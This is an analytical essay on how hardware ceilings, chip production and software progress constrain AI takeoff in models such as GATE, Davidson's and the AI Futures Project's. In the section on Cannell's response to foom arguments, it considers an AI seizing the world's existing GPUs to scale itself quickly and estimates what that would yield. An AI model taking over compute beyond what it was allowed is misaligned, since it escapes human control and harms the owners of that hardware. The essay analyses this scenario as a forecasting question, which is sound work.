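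GATE simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and economic growth. Its default ceiling is 1e23 FLOP a year per dollar of hardware, compared with 1e18 at the start of 2025, leaving 5 OOMs of headroom. Epoch AI derives this ceiling from the CMOS limit of about 5e15 FLOP/J, assuming that electricity falls to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and spreading the cost over ten years. Epoch AI allows for an error of 2 OOMs in either direction.

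The default overstates the headroom because its ceiling is for 4-bit operations, while its starting value is an H100's 16-bit rate. Using Epoch AI's 16-bit figure of 3e14 FLOP/J would lower the ceiling to 1e22 and the headroom to 4 orders of magnitude. If electricity also stayed at 10 cents, the headroom would be 3 orders of magnitude, close to the 2,300-fold price headroom derived earlier.

Even 3 OOMs of hardware headroom might be enough for full automation in GATE. By default, automating every task takes 10^36.5 FLOP of effective training compute, and the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5e25 FLOP. Using more compute at inference can replace 2.5 OOMs of training compute, so effective training compute has to rise by 8.3 OOMs. Better software can contribute at most 4 OOMs. The model's initial stock of AI chips performs 1e28 FLOP a year, so using all of it for a single year-long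 run would add 2.3 OOMs. In this extreme case, only 2 OOMs would have to come from better chips, more chips or longer training.

The hardware ceiling could matter much more if AI is harder to build. At the top of Epoch AI's range, full automation takes 1e41 FLOP, which adds 4.5 orders of magnitude to the requirement. Epoch AI lists the most important parameters as the training requirement, the range of compute over which automation happens, and the returns to hardware and software research, but not the hardware ceiling.

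GATE also caps the world's total computation at 2e38 FLOP a year, to keep waste heat from warming the planet too much. The cap is based on an energy budget for computing of 5e22 joules a year, or about 1,600 terawatts, which is 80 times present energy use. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 3 watts per square metre, similar to the net heating that human activity has caused so far. The cap is 10 orders of magnitude above the initial stock of computation, so it has almost no effect until very late in a simulation.

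GATE's dates deserve little weight. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that GATE's default simulation calls for $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025 and predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. The paper describes that growth figure as extremely unlikely to be right.

### Hardware in Davidson's model

Davidson multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run. His best guess is that effective compute has to rise by 4 orders of magnitude to get from 20% to 100% automation. The rise would take about eight years if it were driven by human investment alone. The full model, which includes AI's contribution to research and economic growth, gives a median of about three years.

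In the model, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, compared with 1.25 doublings of efficiency for software. A 207-fold gain in FLOP per dollar therefore requires cumulative spending to rise only 2.9-fold, and a gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude requires a 20-fold rise. The hardware estimate is based on GPUs released between 2006 and 2022. In their roadmaps, foundries promise efficiency gains of 10% to 13% a year from new processes, which suggests that future gains will take considerably more effort.

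Davidson also proposed the method Epoch AI uses to calculate GATE's hardware ceiling. But a hardware ceiling is not among the seven parameters Davidson found most important for takeoff speed. The model's median doubling times help explain why.

| Years before full automation | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar (years) | Doubling time of software efficiency (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
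| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Interpolating between these rates gives a roughly 40-fold gain in FLOP per dollar over the first nine years. FLOP per dollar then grows at least another tenfold in the last year, for a total gain of about 400-fold. This is less than the 2,300-fold price headroom, so a ceiling at the CMOS limit would slow the growth but not stop it before full automation.

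A lower ceiling would matter more. With 12 years of foundry improvements, and if hardware were free, FLOP per dollar could rise by at most 35- to 46-fold. In Davidson's median case, it would reach that limit about a year before full automation. Without further hardware gains, the combined growth of software and FLOP per dollar would then fall by about 40%, which would lengthen the last stage of takeoff but not prevent it.

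### Models that leave out the hardware loops

Recent models concentrate on software. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, predicts the time from AI that can do all of a developer's coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost every cognitive task. It does not model AI automation of chip research or production. A ceiling on chips could affect its results only through the assumed supply of compute, whose growth may slow as developers run into limits on chip production, investment and energy.

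Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, uses judgement to adjust its forecasts for this omission. The model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of automated coding, and Lifland raises this to 60%. One of the main reasons for the increase is AI-driven progress in hardware and the wider economy. Lifland raises the chance of arrival within one year only from 26% to 30%, because hardware takes longer to change than software.

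METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also projects large gains without a hardware loop. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and assumes that compute keeps growing at current rates. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. The top of that range, 7 orders of magnitude, is 3 above GATE's default software ceiling.

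### Limits as a brake

Some writers expect an even faster takeoff, known as "foom", in which an AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, considers this plausible. Jacob Cannell's 2023 response, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, argues that foom is possible but that physical and engineering limits make it unlikely.

Cannell reasons that an AI's power depends on how much intelligence it gets from each operation, how many operations it gets per joule or per dollar, and how much energy and money it has. A sudden jump in power of many orders of magnitude has to come from at least one of these factors, and Cannell argues that none of them can change that quickly.

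Cannell compares chips with the brain in operations per joule. Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell estimates that a brain performs perhaps 1e14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 1e-13 joules per operation. A millionfold improvement would reduce this to 1e-19 joules, slightly less than one electronvolt, which is too little for a reliable operation that erases information. Reversible computers could use less energy, but they would probably have to be much larger, slower or less tolerant of errors.

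Cannell also thinks advanced CMOS is approaching a point where designers can improve one property only by giving up another. New GPUs take months or years to arrive, so an AI could not redesign its own hardware during a takeoff lasting weeks.

The remaining way to get more hardware quickly is to take over existing chips. Cannell estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could perform about 1e26 FLOP a day. Training a human-level AI might take 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP, and each further level perhaps ten times more. A week on every GPU in the world would not quite produce an AI one level above human at the upper estimate, but might produce one three levels above at the lower estimate.

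Cannell thinks a sudden jump in software is also unlikely. Evolution found similar neural circuits in several separate lineages, and AI researchers later arrived at similar methods, so a radically better design would have to be very hard to find.

The argument is strong against a takeoff within weeks, at least for hardware, but weaker against one that lasts several years, because limits on money, energy and chip supply can change in that time. Even if chips never matched the brain's efficiency, a gigawatt data centre would use as much power as 100 million brains at Cannell's 10 watts each. A site of that size with Rubin chips would hold about 400,000 GPUs and perform up to 1.4e26 16-bit operations a day, more than Cannell's estimate for all the high-end GPUs in the world. Cannell expected the supply of compute to grow, but also people and their AI tools to become more capable in the meantime,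 which would make it harder for a single AI to overtake everyone else.

The software part of the argument has held up less well. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms were improving about threefold a year, which compounds to 27-fold in three years. Progress has been fairly steady, as Cannell expected, but it doesn't suggest that software was already near its best possible form.

Software gains also need no new chips. Davidson expects that AI able to do all cognitive work would increase the labour available for software research more than tenfold, and that software efficiency would then double within about a month. Davidson thinks it more likely than not that progress would keep accelerating until AI's total cognitive output had risen by several orders of magnitude.

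A shortage of chips for experiments could still slow this loop. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* models the rate of software improvement as research effort divided by a difficulty that grows with each advance. In this model, compute for experiments accounts for almost all of the research effort once AI has automated most of the labour. Progress during a takeoff of a few months would therefore depend on how many chips developers already have, because few more could be added in time, even if the ceiling on future chips were very high.

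### Chips as a later source of acceleration

Hardware headroom matters more if the software loop stalls. AI could then work on chip design and manufacturing, and the extra compute could restart progress in software. Davidson thinks AI will automate a significant part of hardware research years before it can do all cognitive work. AI might also raise the output of existing chip factories and speed up the construction of new ones.

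AI-assisted chip design could bring the quickest gains, because existing factories can make better designs. But design alone has limited room to improve energy efficiency. With present wires and voltage, arithmetic circuits like the recent ones described earlier would be only about twice as efficient as Rubin, while circuits that needed as few transistor switches as the CMOS model's central case would be seven to nine times as efficient. The remaining headroom depends on better memory, new devices and new manufacturing processes, all of which engineers have to build and test.

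The 2026 chips show no clear sign that this loop is accelerating. At 16 bits, Rubin performs no more operations per transistor than the H100 did four years earlier, and TSMC now introduces a full manufacturing node only about every three years. This is weak evidence about the future because companies designed these chips before the strongest current AI systems existed.

Equipment is another constraint. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. If that were the only limit, reaching the 16-bit CMOS ceiling would take five to seven months, instead of 40 to 55 years at the pace of recent manufacturing nodes. But experiments and factory construction are unlikely to speed up that much. Epoch AI cites a study of 635 chip factories begun between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction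 to production, depending on the region.

GATE represents these bottlenecks as a cost that rises steeply with the speed of expansion. Let x be the computing power added in a year as a share of the existing stock. With the default values, the cost relative to the stock's value at current prices is

((2x + 1)⁴ − 1) / 8

Adding 25% to the stock of chips in a year costs twice their normal price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times as much, and doubling the stock costs ten times as much. This penalty looks too steep for recent conditions. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, while the price of a given amount of computation has fallen.

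New chips also take time to replace old ones. A software improvement can run on every existing chip, but a hardware improvement reaches only the chips made after it. If a breakthrough made new chips ten times as powerful for the same price, and owners replaced 30% of their chips each year (GATE's default depreciation rate), total computing power would be 3.7 times its original level after one year and 5.6 times after two. More factories could speed this up, but they would take about two years to start production.
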